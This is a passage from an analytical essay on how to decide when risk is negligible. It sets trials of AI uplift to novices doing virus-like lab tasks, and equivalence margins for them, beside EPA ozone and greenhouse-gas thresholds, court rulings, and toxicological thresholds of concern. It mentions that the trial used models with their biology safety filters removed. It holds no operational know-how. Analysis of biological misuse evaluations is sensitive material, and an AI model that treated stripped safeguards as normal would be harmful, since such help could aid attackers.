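In practice, Amazon was more careful than its rule required. Gupta and colleagues recommend further investigation in all four domains, including those that did not pass, and say that developers should respond to results on the other conditions too. The retest deserves some scepticism because Gupta and colleagues describe the radiological result as only slightly above the cutoff, and an unchanged model could easily land below it on a second attempt. To show that the new safeguards worked, Amazon would need to publish the size of the drop and its range of uncertainty.

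### Nine successes in a laboratory

A good written plan doesn't show that somebody could carry it out. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested novices' practical skill in a laboratory over eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. The main outcome was the share who completed the three core tasks.

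Five people in the internet group succeeded, or 6.6%, and four in the AI group, or 5.2%. The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two upper ends match by coincidence.)

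Before this, two influential studies from 2024 had found no statistically significant effect. RAND, an American research organisation, compared attack plans from 15 small teams, and OpenAI gave written biology tasks to 50 experts and 50 students. Both studies used models that are now long out of date and neither involved laboratory work, so the Active Site trial is much stronger evidence about practical skill.

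AI helped less than predicted. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biology experts and skilled forecasters to predict the outcome. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet and 27% with AI. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

### What the null result left open

The comparison between 5.2% and 6.6% is based on only nine people who succeeded, too few to show that AI gave no help. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result and that a precise estimate would need a larger sample.

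The researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, and 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial would probably have missed a rise to about 12%, which is a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

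Other results point towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These secondary results are less direct evidence about the full sequence, but they are hard to reconcile with a claim that the models were useless.

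*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a paper on machine-learning methods, sensibly labels a result "no difference detected", which should not be read as equivalence, when the range of uncertainty includes zero difference but is too wide to show that the methods are alike. The forecasters reacted roughly as this label would suggest. When Parry and colleagues told them the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 30 did not change their estimate and nine raised it.

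The result also comes from mid-2025 models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Many had also requested wrong ones and used those, and only 29 ended up with a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Much of the failure came from wrong advice, including mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found 2026 models no longer make. They expect that later trials could find more uplift.

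### Testing whether uplift is negligible

In an ordinary test, researchers assume that AI makes no difference and look for evidence against that assumption. A small or noisy trial often provides too little evidence to reject it, which tends to favour the developer. In an equivalence test, researchers instead assume that uplift is at least as large as a margin they fixed beforehand, and they have to find evidence against that, so a small or noisy trial counts against the developer.

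For misuse, only the upper end of the uncertainty range has to lie below the margin, because a model that makes attackers less effective is not a misuse concern. Medical researchers call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test.

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect an improvement and did not report a margin. With an upper limit of 2.62, the trial would pass a 2.8-fold margin but fail a twofold one. Some drug trials use a more lenient 90% range, which would lower the upper limit for the main outcome to about 2.2, still too high for the twofold margin.

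The pass at 2.8 is weak evidence. Anthropic chose that number for scores on written plans, and applying it to this trial after the results defeats the purpose of fixing a margin in advance. The pooled range also describes a single typical task, and small gains on several tasks can multiply into a larger gain on the whole sequence.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own workings, avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin that its data support. For the laboratory trial, the equivalent result would be that AI raised the success rate by no more than 2.62-fold, at the usual level of confidence. Readers who care about a twofold increase would see at once that the trial can't rule it out. This is better than reporting "no significant uplift", and every uplift trial could do it without extra work, though somebody would still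 have to decide whether a 2.62-fold increase is acceptable.

The verdict also depends on whether the margin is a ratio or a difference. As a difference, the trial is compatible with a rise of up to about 7 percentage points, which would fail a five-point margin but is within Amazon's ten-point cutoff. It is also within the ten-point cutoff for laboratory work in Righetti's 2025 bioterrorism report, which at least concerns practical skill and came out before the trial's results. Righetti co-authored the trial, so the team could easily have adopted that margin in advance.

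### How large a trial has to be

A larger trial narrows the range. The table shows how many people each group would need if 6.6% succeed without AI. The middle column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given uplift with a two-sided 5% test. The last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of ruling out that much uplift, using the upper end of a 95% range, if AI makes no difference.

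| Uplift ratio | People per group to detect it | People per group to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,090 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 320 | 460 |
| 2.8 | 120 | 210 |

Detecting a doubling with a two-sided test takes about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. With the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, about 250 would be enough. With the 95% chance of detection that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, a two-sided test needs about 530. Ruling out a doubling takes 460 if AI gives no help at all. If it gives a little, the trial has to be larger because the result will be closer to the margin.

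Trials of this size would be expensive and slow. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and whose staff worked on the trial. Four new leading models came out during the trial. METR therefore suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year, on a schedule not tied to any one model's release, and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies run before each release.

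Researchers could also get more information from the same number of people by choosing a task that more of them can do. If 30% succeed without AI, about 76 people per group are enough to rule out a doubling. But results from an easier task are weaker evidence about the difficult work that stops most attackers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends checking in a pilot whether scores bunch at the top or bottom of the scale, and recording beforehand both the smallest effect the trial can detect and the smallest that would matter in practice. Active Site ran pilots, but these too made the tasks look easier than they were.

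### How drug regulators choose a margin

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a new drug that is cheaper or safer than the standard one. They need to show only that it isn't much less effective, not that it works better.

American regulators usually expect researchers to derive the margin in two steps. The researchers first make a cautious estimate of the standard drug's benefit, using earlier trials that compared it with a placebo. They then decide with clinicians how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose. Suppose the standard drug prevented 10 deaths per 100 patients in earlier trials, with a range from 6 to 14, so the cautious estimate is 6. If clinicians insist on keeping at least half of that benefit, the margin is 3, and the new drug passes only if the upper end of the range for extra deaths is below 3 per 100.

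CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia, shows the last step. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), an AI paper that uses the same method, reports that CAP-IT set its margin at 8 percentage points. The difference between the groups was 0.1 points, with a 90% range from −3.8 to 3.9. The whole range was well within the margin, so the trial passed. An 8-point margin was acceptable for that outcome in those patients, but it wouldn't automatically be acceptable in other trials, such as one where the outcome is death.

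Uplift trials have no equivalent of the placebo trials, because nobody can run an experiment that links a laboratory score to the number of people attackers kill. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of the larger uplift a future trial might find, and urges companies to think in advance about which results should trigger safeguards, but it doesn't derive a margin.

The closest substitute is expert judgement. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how they would react if a later trial found larger effects. The median forecast for the yearly chance of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and to 1.3% if 50% of participants succeeded. The forecast risk rose almost linearly, by about 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of uplift.

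That is enough to sketch a margin based on harm. The survey defined a large outbreak as one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. If each outbreak kills 100,000 people, a point of uplift adds about 20 expected deaths a year. Someone willing to accept up to 100 added expected deaths a year would set the margin at five points. The Active Site trial would fail because its upper limit is about 7 points. A trial would need nearly 400 people per group to have a good chance of passing.

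This margin depends on shaky forecasts. Before the forecasters knew the trial's results, the middle half of their estimates of outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%. They may also have treated a strong trial result as a sign of what AI in general could do, rather than only what the tested models would add. In Righetti's model, ten points of uplift in laboratory skill, together with better attack plans, add 12,000 expected deaths a year, while the forecasters' figures imply about 200. On Righetti's figures, a limit of 100 added deaths would require a margin of less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a trial would need more than a million people in each group to show that uplift was below it.

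## Air pollution law: the one per cent screen and its limits

Setting any margin based on harm requires deciding how much harm is too small to count. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to make such decisions under American air pollution law for almost 50 years, and judges have told it which reasons it may use.

The leading case is *Alabama Power v. Costle*, decided in 1979 by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. It concerned EPA's regulations for preventing "significant deterioration" in places where the air was still clean, according to ELR's abstract, *Alabama Power Co. v. Costle* (1979). The Clean Air Act covered any physical change to a major plant that increased its emissions, but EPA had exempted increases below 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the type of plant. The court rejected this exemption as too generous but said that agencies may usually overlook truly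 trivial matters even where the statute makes no exception for them.

The agency has to show that regulating would bring only "a gain of trivial or no value". It can't use this power where regulation would do some good but cost more than the good is worth. It can weigh costs only if the particular statute allows it. EPA responded in 1980 by setting much lower cutoffs for each pollutant, such as 40 tons a year for sulphur dioxide and 0.6 tons a year for lead.

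The ruling separates trivial harm from excessive cost as reasons for calling uplift negligible. A regulator might well decide not to withhold the hypothetical model with 1.1-fold uplift because withholding it would cost $100 million per death prevented. Under *Alabama Power*, though, the regulator couldn't defend that decision by calling the 100 added deaths a year trivial. It would have to say it was accepting the deaths because of the cost, and cite a law that allowed it to do so.

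### The ozone rule: a screen, then a cost test

Ground-level ozone damages the lungs. It forms from nitrogen oxides and organic vapours, which can drift hundreds of miles from the power stations, factories and vehicles that emit them. The Clean Air Act therefore requires each state to prohibit emissions that "contribute significantly" to another state's failure to meet the national air standard. A monitor meets the ozone standard if its fourth-highest daily reading each year, averaged over three years, is no more than 70 parts per billion (ppb).

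The statute doesn't define "contribute" or "significantly". EPA gives the two words separate meanings through a procedure in four steps, which EPA's *Interstate Transport Plan Review for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS* (2026) sets out:

1. Find the monitors that are likely to fail the standard or struggle to keep meeting it.
2. Use an air quality model to estimate how much ozone each upwind state adds at those monitors, averaged over the days with the most ozone. States that add less than a cutoff drop out.
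3. For the remaining states, weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the improvement in air quality, to decide how much of each state's contribution is "significant".
4. Make those cuts enforceable.

The traditional cutoff in step 2 is 1% of the standard, or 0.70 ppb. A state above it doesn't necessarily have to do anything, because step 3 may show that it has no reasonable cuts left to make. For states above the cutoff, then, the 1% figure is only a screening threshold. But EPA treats a state below the cutoff as not contributing at all, and so excuses it before anyone has examined what it could cheaply cut.

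A contribution of one per cent of the standard can be a large share of the excess above it, and it sounds small partly because it is compared with the whole standard. At a monitor that reads 72 ppb, which is 2 ppb above the limit, an upwind state that adds 0.70 ppb supplies an amount equal to 35% of the excess.

EPA chose such a low figure mainly because of what it calls collective contribution. Much of the ozone that crosses state lines comes from many states that each add a little. In a hypothetical case, a monitor reads 74 ppb, which is 4 ppb over the standard, and ten upwind states add 1.5 ppb each. Together they add 15 ppb, almost four times the excess. A 5% cutoff, or 3.5 ppb, would exempt all ten, and the downwind state would have to solve the problem alone or its residents would keep breathing the ozone.

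The 1% cutoff has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the ten states added 0.6 ppb each, all of them would fall below it, even though their combined 6 ppb would still be more than the excess. Any cutoff for individual contributors will miss some combinations like this, so EPA needed to know how often they occur in practice.

### How EPA compared cutoffs

In August 2018 EPA published a memo comparing the 1% cutoff with two alternatives, 1 ppb and 2 ppb. For every monitor with a problem, it added up the ozone from all upwind states and calculated what share came from states above each cutoff. Nationally, the 1% cutoff captured 77% of the upwind ozone and the 1 ppb cutoff 70%. EPA concluded that the 1% and 1 ppb results were similar enough for states to use 1 ppb, but warned that 2 ppb captured notably less at most monitors.

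This is a better way to justify a cutoff than anything in the AI trials, because it measures the total that the cutoff misses. It still leaves room for discretion. EPA reasonably describes 70% and 77% as "generally comparable", but the share of ozone that escapes examination rises from 23% to 30%, almost a third more. The memo doesn't use the health effects of ozone to work out how much is acceptable to miss.

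The choice between 0.70 and 1 ppb matters to any state whose contribution falls between them. In 2023 EPA returned to the 1% threshold when it rejected many states' plans, and several states sued because they had relied on the memo. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Kentucky, ruled in 2024 that the memo had made 1 ppb "presumptively acceptable". The Fifth Circuit sided with Mississippi on similar grounds in 2025.

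In January 2026 EPA proposed to use 1 ppb as the starting point for every state under the current ozone standard. It cited those rulings, the states' reliance on its memo, and newer modelling in which the gap between the two cutoffs shrinks to five percentage points. It also wanted states with similar contributions to get similar treatment. These are mostly reasons of fairness and consistency, which are legitimate but wouldn't help anyone choose a cutoff for the first time. EPA also asked for comments on looser cutoffs, including 2 ppb and 5%, but said it knew of no information supporting them.

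### Responsibility by cost instead of by share

EPA first had to defend having a separate cost step. The D.C. Circuit had held that EPA could require each upwind state to make cuts only in proportion to the ozone it contributes. In *EPA v. EME Homer City* (2014), the Supreme Court disagreed and allowed EPA to require whatever cuts each state could make below a given cost per ton.

Proportional cuts are hard to calculate, though they sound fairer. One state's emissions can reach several others, each of which receives ozone from several directions, so a cut that is proportionate for one downwind state will be too large or too small for another. Proportional cuts would also be tough on a state that had already paid for good pollution controls, because its remaining emissions would be more expensive to remove. Under EPA's method, such a state has to do little more, while a state that has neglected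 cheap controls has to install them.

The Court added two limits. EPA can't make a state cut more than is needed to solve the problem in every downwind state it affects, and it can't require cuts that would bring the state's contribution below the 1% cutoff in every downwind state. Because of the second limit, setting the cutoff too high not only exempts more states but also limits the cuts EPA can require from the rest.

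EPA used the method again in its 2023 Good Neighbor Plan, which set limits for power plants and factories in 23 states, but lower courts blocked the plan in several of them. In 2024, the Supreme Court suspended it in *Ohio v. EPA* while the litigation continued, because EPA had not explained whether the cuts would still be cost-effective with fewer states taking part. EPA replied that December that the answer would be the same for a smaller group. It said the method determines each state's obligations separately and already allows for many states contributing together.

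Since then EPA has reversed its position. Its January 2026 proposal would approve eight states' plans without requiring further cuts. The Environmental Defense Fund objects in *EPA Unveils Proposal to Revoke Parts of Good Neighbor Plan* (2026) that people downwind would suffer from pollution they "did not create and cannot control". In March the Fifth Circuit threw out EPA's earlier rejection of Texas's plan, on the grounds that EPA had not settled how it would judge such plans. According to an EPA fact sheet, a second proposal covering the other states in the Good Neighbor Plan was due in 2026. The timeline in *Air Transport Rules*, from Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), runs to July 2026 and records no final version of either proposal. The Good Neighbor Plan remains suspended.

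### Too small to tell from the weather

EPA justifies its threshold for individual plants differently. A company building a large new plant must show that the plant won't cause or contribute to a breach of an air standard. The full analysis adds the plant's emissions to those of nearby sources and to background pollution. EPA lets the company skip most of this work if the plant's own modelled effect is below a significant impact level, a de minimis threshold for a single source.

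EPA's current approach, which dates from 2018, bases these levels on the natural variability of monitor readings. Even if emissions never changed, the weather would raise or lower a monitor's three-year figure somewhat. EPA estimated this variation by repeatedly drawing random samples from the monitor's past readings and recalculating the figure each time. It then took the range that contained the middle half of the results, and used the range at a typical monitor to set a national level. The resulting levels were 1 ppb for ozone and, for fine particles, 1.2 micrograms per cubic metre over a day and 0.2 over a year.

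The calculation depends on a judgment, because EPA had to choose the range. If it had used the 95% range, which is more common in science, the levels would have been almost three times as high, or about 2.9 ppb for ozone. EPA chose the narrower range to be cautious, which was probably wise, but it couldn't have based that choice on variability alone.

The ozone level for a single new plant is 1 ppb, the same level EPA now proposes for all sources in an upwind state combined. The two levels belong to different rules and don't conflict, but several new plants could each fall below the single-plant level and together exceed the statewide one.

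The D.C. Circuit had dealt with this sort of problem in *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2013). EPA's earlier regulations for fine particles had automatically excused a plant if its effect was below the significant impact level. Suppose an area's daily figure is 34.5 micrograms and the standard is 35. A plant that adds 1.0 would be below the significant impact level of 1.2 but would push the area over the standard. EPA conceded that its regulations wrongly left permitting authorities no discretion to demand a full analysis in such a case, and the court struck down that part. It did not decide whether EPA may use significant impact levels at all.

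EPA issued the 2018 levels as guidance, and permitting authorities must justify using them in each case. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the guidance. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in 2020 because the guidance was not a final decision that a court could review, so the central legal question is still open.

### Whether noise means harmless

A plant's pollution may still do harm when it is too small to distinguish from the effects of weather. Weather raises readings in some years and lowers them in others, so its effects largely cancel out over time. A new plant that adds 0.9 ppb every summer raises the average concentration people breathe by 0.9 ppb, however much the weather varies. Ten such plants could add 9 ppb, which would be easy to detect.

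EPA can know that the effect exists without seeing it in the monitor's readings, because engineers can measure what comes out of the chimney and an air quality model can estimate where it goes. Noise in the readings limits what one can learn from that monitor but has little bearing on the health of the people living nearby.

EPA's approach has some merit as a way to save work. Whether an area meets its standard depends partly on the weather, and a plant whose effect is smaller than the variation weather causes will seldom decide the outcome. EPA also sets the threshold in advance from national data, so it doesn't rise when a company runs a poorer test, as a cutoff based on the size of an uplift trial would. But the case for the screen holds only where pollution is far enough below the standard to leave room for the plant's contribution, as EPA had to concede in 2013.

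The noise is far worse for catastrophic misuse of AI. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people is 1% a year and AI doubles it to 2%. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. Yet the chance of seeing no attack in 50 years would be 61% without AI and 36% with it, so 50 years without an attack would be only weak evidence about whether AI had made a difference. A rule that ignored every change too small to detect in the historical record would ignore this one, along with much larger ones.

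### Greenhouse gases and the choice of denominator

Ozone rules deal with dozens of contributors, but carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so every source on Earth adds to the same total and nearly all of them look small.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), EPA argued that Massachusetts had no right to sue over the agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because the cars contributed so little to the state's injuries. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, saying that agencies "do not generally resolve massive problems in one fell regulatory swoop" and that a cut in American emissions would slow the global increase whatever China and India did. It also pointed out that American transport produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide.

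The ruling strongly supports taking small steps, but that part of it concerned who may bring a lawsuit. It did not define how large a contribution must be before EPA has to regulate it. The statute also sets different standards for vehicles and fixed sources. The test for vehicles is whether their emissions "cause, or contribute to" dangerous pollution. The test for power plants and other fixed sources is whether a category of them "causes, or contributes significantly to" it, so some contributions from fixed sources must be too small to meet that standard.

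EPA set a numerical threshold for "significantly" only once, in a rule issued in January 2021, during the last days of the first Trump administration. The cutoff was 3% of national greenhouse gas emissions, and power plants were far above it. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down a few months later on procedural grounds, so no court ruled on the 3% cutoff itself.

The 3% cutoff would have had a large effect on sources other than power plants. In 2015 EPA calculated that fossil-fuel power plants produced almost a third of national emissions, nearly three times as much as the next ten categories of fixed sources combined. Those ten categories therefore produced about 11%, and at most three of them could have been above 3%. EPA could have lost the power to regulate most of the ten, even though together they emitted several times the cutoff. A 1% cutoff would have caught more of them, but the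 2021 rule, unlike the ozone memo, included no test of how much each cutoff would miss.

The second Trump administration has gone much further. In June 2025, EPA (2025) proposed to find that power plants themselves don't contribute significantly, and gave three reasons:

- their emissions are "a small and decreasing part of global emissions"
- cost-effective controls are not reasonably available
- the administration's priority is to promote public welfare through energy from fossil fuels

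Only the first concerns the size of the contribution, and it depends on comparing emissions with the global total instead of the national one. American power plants produced a quarter of the country's greenhouse gases in 2022 but only about 3% of the world's. In *EPA Proposes to Eliminate Power Sector Greenhouse Gas Emissions Regulations*, a legal analysis from Harvard, Jenks and Dewey (2025) doubt that the global total is the right comparison and argue that 3% of it is significant anyway. According to *Cheat Sheet on the EPA's Repeal of Power Plant Carbon Emissions*, by the environmental group NRDC, the American power sector would be the world's fifth-largest emitter if it were a country. A rule that excused every emitter of that size or smaller would therefore excuse all but about four countries.

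The other two reasons concern whether regulating is wise. EPA defended considering them by proposing that "significance" should depend on what a regulation would achieve, and it compared this to the ozone rule, where cost also helps define what is significant. Jenks and Dewey reply that, for power plants, the statute requires EPA to decide first whether a category contributes significantly to dangerous pollution, and to consider cost only afterwards, when it sets the standard. If EPA reverses the order, the largest source in the country can count as insignificant because other sources would also have to make cuts.

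They are right about the danger, however the courts interpret the statute. The proposal calls contributions negligible largely on the judgement that the controls cost too much. *Alabama Power* requires agencies to keep the question of whether a contribution is negligible separate from the question of cost. Even under the ozone rule, EPA considers cost only after the 1% screen, when it already knows how much each state contributes.

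### "No meaningful effect"

In September 2026 EPA finalized its repeal of most of the 2024 limits on power plants, mainly because it considered the required technology unavailable at the necessary scale. It also proposed repealing all the remaining limits. In support of this proposal, EPA (2026) states that even ending all carbon dioxide emissions from American power plants would have "no meaningful effect" on the global climate. It calls the link between the plants and any harm to health "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted".

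Its fact sheet doesn't specify how large an effect would be meaningful, but the power plants' effect can be roughly estimated. American power plants emit about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is that each trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If the plants' emissions stayed level for 75 years, they would add about 0.05°C. That is less than the difference between one year's global average temperature and the next, so it would be hard to detect. It would also affect billions of people for centuries. Whether it is negligible depends on how much damage 0.05°C does, which can't be judged from the small size of the temperature change.

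EPA's argument that American cuts would be futile is stronger. Those cuts won't stop climate change on their own if other countries' emissions keep growing, but the Supreme Court had already said that this was no reason to do nothing. To show that the cuts achieve nothing at all, EPA would need evidence that other countries would increase their emissions to match.

EPA made a similar argument about vehicles in February 2026, when it repealed its 2009 finding that their greenhouse gases contribute to dangerous pollution. It relied mainly on a narrower reading of the statute, but also argued that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have no material effect on the global climate by 2100. NRDC and its partners sued on the day EPA published the repeal.

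The repeal of the power plant rules is also in court. Environmental and health groups sued in September 2026 (Gopal, 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*), and a coalition of 21 states and four cities followed on 1 October. Plumer (2026) writes in *States Sue Over Trump’s Repeal of Climate Rules for Power Plants* that a ruling for EPA on whether the plants' emissions endanger anyone could stop future administrations from regulating them. The D.C. Circuit had not ruled by early November (Jones, 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*), and the repeal was due to take effect on 16 November.

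The judges may not rule on negligible contributions in this case, because they can uphold or strike down the final repeal based on the technology alone. The claim of "no meaningful effect" supports a proposal that EPA has not yet finalized.

States also disagree about the legal question. In comments published by the Iowa Attorney General, one group of states supported EPA's view in 2025 that it needs a separate finding of significant contribution for greenhouse gases. In comments published by the California Attorney General, another group argued that the statute regulates categories of sources, so EPA needs no new finding for each pollutant.

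### Two traffic plans and a forest

An English case shows the effect of a law that requires officials to add contributions together. The case concerned Ashdown Forest in Sussex, where nitrogen from car exhausts can damage the heathland. English regulations, which come from European conservation law, require planners to assess any plan likely to have a significant effect on such a site "either alone or in combination with other plans or projects".

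Lewes District Council and the South Downs National Park Authority estimated that their joint housing plan would add 190 vehicles a day to a main road by the forest. Official road guidance treated an increase below 1,000 vehicles a day as too small to need further study, and Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, agreed that the plan could go ahead without further study. But a plan by neighbouring Wealden District Council would add 950 vehicles a day to the same road. Each plan was under the cutoff, but together they would add 1,140 vehicles a day, which was over it.

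Wealden challenged the joint plan, and in *Wealden v Secretary of State* (2017) the High Court agreed that the authorities had broken the law by applying the cutoff to each plan alone. Mr Justice Jay saw no sensible reason to ignore the total when anyone could add the two figures. He quashed part of the joint plan.

In effect, the ruling turned a cutoff for each plan into a limit on the total traffic that all the plans together could add without further study. The court didn't say that 190 vehicles a day were harmful, or that 1,000 was the wrong cutoff. If the total had been below 1,000, the authorities could have stopped there. Because it was above, they had to carry out a proper assessment, which might still have found no damage.

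This was easy because the plans were public and used the same unit. The English rule is also stricter in one way than EPA's 1% screen, because EPA allows for collective contribution only when it chooses the cutoff and never adds up the contributions below it at a particular monitor. Ten states that add 0.6 ppb each would therefore all drop out under EPA's method.

### What an uplift evaluator has to work with

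The ozone rule depends on a measured total, a health-based standard, and a model that divides that total among its sources, while an uplift evaluator has much less to work with.

| What the ozone rule needs | Where EPA gets it | What an uplift evaluator has |
|---|---|---|
| A measured total | Monitors that record ozone | Nothing comparable, because successful attacks are too rare |
| A standard based on health | The limit of 70 ppb | No agreed limit, only proposals |
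| A model that assigns shares | Emissions records and air quality modelling | Trials that estimate the effect of one AI system on a proxy task |

The most important limit is that AI risk has no equivalent of the ozone standard. A 1% cutoff is meaningful in air law because EPA has already set 70 ppb as the most ozone people should have to breathe, without being allowed to consider cost. One per cent of an undefined amount of risk is also undefined. Governments could set a standard without any new science by stating, as nuclear regulators do, how many expected deaths a year they would tolerate, in this case from AI-assisted attacks. Researchers could then use that number to help calculate a trial's equivalence margin.

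Even so, copying the 1% cutoff would fail because the uplift at that cutoff could be too small to measure. Suppose a government tolerated 100 added deaths a year from all AI systems together. One per cent of that is one death. If attacks cause 1,000 expected deaths a year without AI, a system would reach the cutoff with an uplift ratio of 1.001. At a baseline success rate of 0.2%, a trial would need about eight billion people in each group to detect that uplift.

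Uplift is harder than ozone to divide into shares. EPA's ozone model divides up a total, so the shares add up to that total by design, but the uplift from separate AI systems may not add up to their combined uplift. Suppose that either of two AI systems raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.2% to 0.56%, and that using both gives no further help. Adding the two increases gives 0.72 percentage points, twice the true figure of 0.36. Measuring each system against a world where the other is available gives zero for both. Neighbouring states that emit nitrogen oxides are not substitutes in this way, because the wind carries each state's emissions whatever the other does.

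Some features of the ozone rule can be applied to AI without any of these things. An evaluator can screen systems with a cheap automated exam, then openly consider the cost of safeguards only for those that score above the cutoff. A developer could then no longer call its system's contribution negligible merely because the safeguards were expensive.

Evaluators could also borrow the principle behind *EME Homer City* that every contributor above the screen should take the cheap measures, even before anyone has determined who is responsible for which harm. If a filter costs little, every developer whose system is above the screen would install one, including those with only a small share of the risk. EPA can compare costs across states because it counts tons of pollution, but AI safety has no equivalent unit. The number of dangerous requests that get past a filter in a standard test might be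 a rough substitute, though it would overstate the value of a filter that stops clumsy attackers but lets skilled ones through.

The exception from 2013 would be the easiest to adopt. A company's rules could say that a system below the cutoff still gets a full assessment if there is reason to think the total risk is already close to the limit, for instance because several similar systems have come out since the company set the cutoff. Following *Wealden* would be stricter, since the company would have to consider those other systems every time. The two councils could read each other's traffic forecasts, but an AI company often has no access to its competitors' trial results, so someone outside the companies would probably have to collect the figures.

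## Toxicology: safe-enough doses and mixtures

EPA can draw on decades of research into ozone's effects on people, but toxicologists often have to judge a chemical that nobody has tested, such as a trace of adhesive that seeps from a package into food. They can't put each one through years of animal studies, so they work out a dose at which almost any chemical should be harmless, called the threshold of toxicological concern. Someone judging a newly trained AI model also has little direct evidence of the harm it may do. Unlike most AI cutoffs, the toxicologists' thresholds have a published derivation.

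### How 613 chemicals set the limit for an untested one

Munro and colleagues calculated the standard thresholds in 1996. As More, Bampidis and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach*, explain for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the calculation went as follows:

1. Collect 2,941 no-effect doses for 613 chemicals. A no-effect dose is the highest dose at which an animal study found no harm.
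2. Keep the lowest one for each chemical, from the most sensitive species, sex and type of harm. If the study was short, divide the dose by three to allow for longer exposure.
3. Sort the chemicals into three classes by structure, using 33 questions that other toxicologists had published in 1978. Class I chemicals are simple and the body breaks them down easily, while Class III chemicals have structures that give no strong presumption of safety.
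4. Find the 5th percentile of the no-effect doses in each class, so that about 95% of the chemicals have a higher one.
5. Divide by 100, the usual safety factor, because people may be more sensitive than laboratory animals and some people are more sensitive than others.

In Class III the 5th percentile was 150 micrograms (millionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100 gives 1.5 micrograms per kilogram, or 90 micrograms a day for a 60-kilogram person. At that intake, a person would exceed an untested chemical's no-effect dose in animals only if the chemical were more than 100 times as potent as the one at the 5th percentile.

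Kroes and colleagues added two lower thresholds in 2004. The first is for organophosphates, a group that includes many insecticides, because their 5th percentile was about a tenth of that for other chemicals that harm the nerves. EFSA applies the same threshold to carbamates, another group of insecticides. The second, derived from a database of cancer studies, is for chemicals that may damage DNA.

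| Type of chemical | Threshold in micrograms per person per day |
|---|---|
| Class I | 1,800 |
| Class II | 540 |
| Class III | 90 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates | 18 |
| May damage DNA | 0.15 |

An assessor who knows a chemical's structure and roughly how much of it people eat can compare that amount with the threshold in the matching row. If people eat less than the threshold, the assessor concludes that harm is unlikely and gives the chemical low priority. If they eat more, the chemical needs its own assessment. EFSA doesn't allow this shortcut where the law requires toxicity data or where good data already exist.

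The 5th percentile is less reliable when it is based on few chemicals. Class II contains only 28, so its percentile depends on the one or two most potent. For this reason, EFSA's scientists recommended in 2012 that assessors treat Class II chemicals as Class III, but they returned to the separate class after a workshop with the World Health Organization. Class III has 448 chemicals, so its percentile is more reliable. *Threshold of Toxicological Concern* recalculated the Class III threshold from 90 chemicals that cause cancer without damaging DNA and got 2 micrograms per kilogram, close to the original 1.5. When the researchers removed a random 5% of the chemicals, the result ranged from 2 to 6. This threefold range matters much less when the threshold already includes a hundredfold safety factor.

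### FDA's half a part per billion

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a single cutoff for chemicals that migrate into food from packaging and equipment. The plastics industry had asked it to exempt any chemical that a test sensitive to 50 parts per billion (ppb) could not detect in food. FDA's *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995) instead set the cutoff at 0.5 ppb of the diet, a hundredth of that level. For someone who eats and drinks three kilograms a day, the cutoff is 1.5 micrograms a day.

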